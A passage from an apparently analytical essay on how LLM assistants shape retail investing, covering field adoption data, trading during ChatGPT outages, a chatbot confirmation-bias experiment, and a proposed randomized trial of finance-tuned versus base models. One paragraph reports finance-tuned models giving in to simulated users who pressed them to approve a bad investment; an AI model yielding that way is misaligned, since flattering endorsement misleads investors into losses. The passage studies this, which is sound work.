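The lifetime simulation assumes that people do everything GPT-5.2 recommends. Baldinger's field data (November 2026) shows what investors did after adopting an assistant built on ChatGPT and Gemini. Adoption raised investment in index funds by 7.6 percentage points relative to individual stocks. The simulation predicts this kind of change, since index funds spread money across many companies. The field data is also more convincing than a high score from an LLM judge because it records what people invested in. But it doesn't show whether each person took a suitable amount of risk, since a broad share fund can still lose a third of its value just before a client needs the money.

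Trading records also suggest that people act on what these models write. According to Koziatek, ordinary investors' trades around company earnings calls have looked more like those of professional institutions since ChatGPT's release. During ChatGPT outages, ordinary investors' trades stopped following its assessments. This is good evidence of influence, because an outage is unlikely to coincide with a change in investors' own opinions. But trading like an institution after an earnings call is not necessarily wise for someone saving for retirement.

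The same influence can reinforce a mistake. For *The double-edged mind*, Damm, Bauer and colleagues (2026) ran an online experiment on how people research investments. As LeCompte describes it, they randomly assigned participants to a search engine, a chatbot running Gemini 2.0 Flash or no tool. The results suggest that chatbots can encourage people to invest in the stock market but also help them confirm what they already believe. Even an unbiased chatbot can provide this confirmation if the user asks for it. Someone convinced that Tesla can only rise might ask for the best reasons to buy it, get an accurate list and invest too much.

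In *Beyond Knowledge to Agency*, simulated users pressed models to approve a bad investment, and four finance-tuned models gave in most often. Their base versions might have given in just as often, so finance tuning may not be the cause. Real investors who want reassurance may also be less persistent than the simulated users.

### The missing field trial

None of these studies of people included a finance-tuned adviser. The nearest substitute is ShiJianBench, where simulated clients of Fin-R1 and FinGPT-MT did worse than those of general-purpose models. Banks may have run trials of their own tuned models without publishing the results.

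A useful trial would randomly assign clients to a tuned model or its base model, with the same data, instructions and safeguards, and then record what they bought. It needn't be very large. Suppose that the share of savings people put into diversified funds has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and that the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level. The number of clients in each group would be about

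*n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² / 5² ≈ 564*

Many banks have that many customers in one city. Experts who didn't know which model had given the advice could then check whether each purchase suited the client. This check is essential because a tuned model could raise the share in diversified funds by recommending them to people like Mr Chen, who should keep his money somewhere safer.

One year of investment returns would be a poor basis for choosing between the models. The model that recommended more shares would probably look better if share prices rose and worse if they fell. Adding more clients wouldn't fix this, because they would all have invested through the same year.
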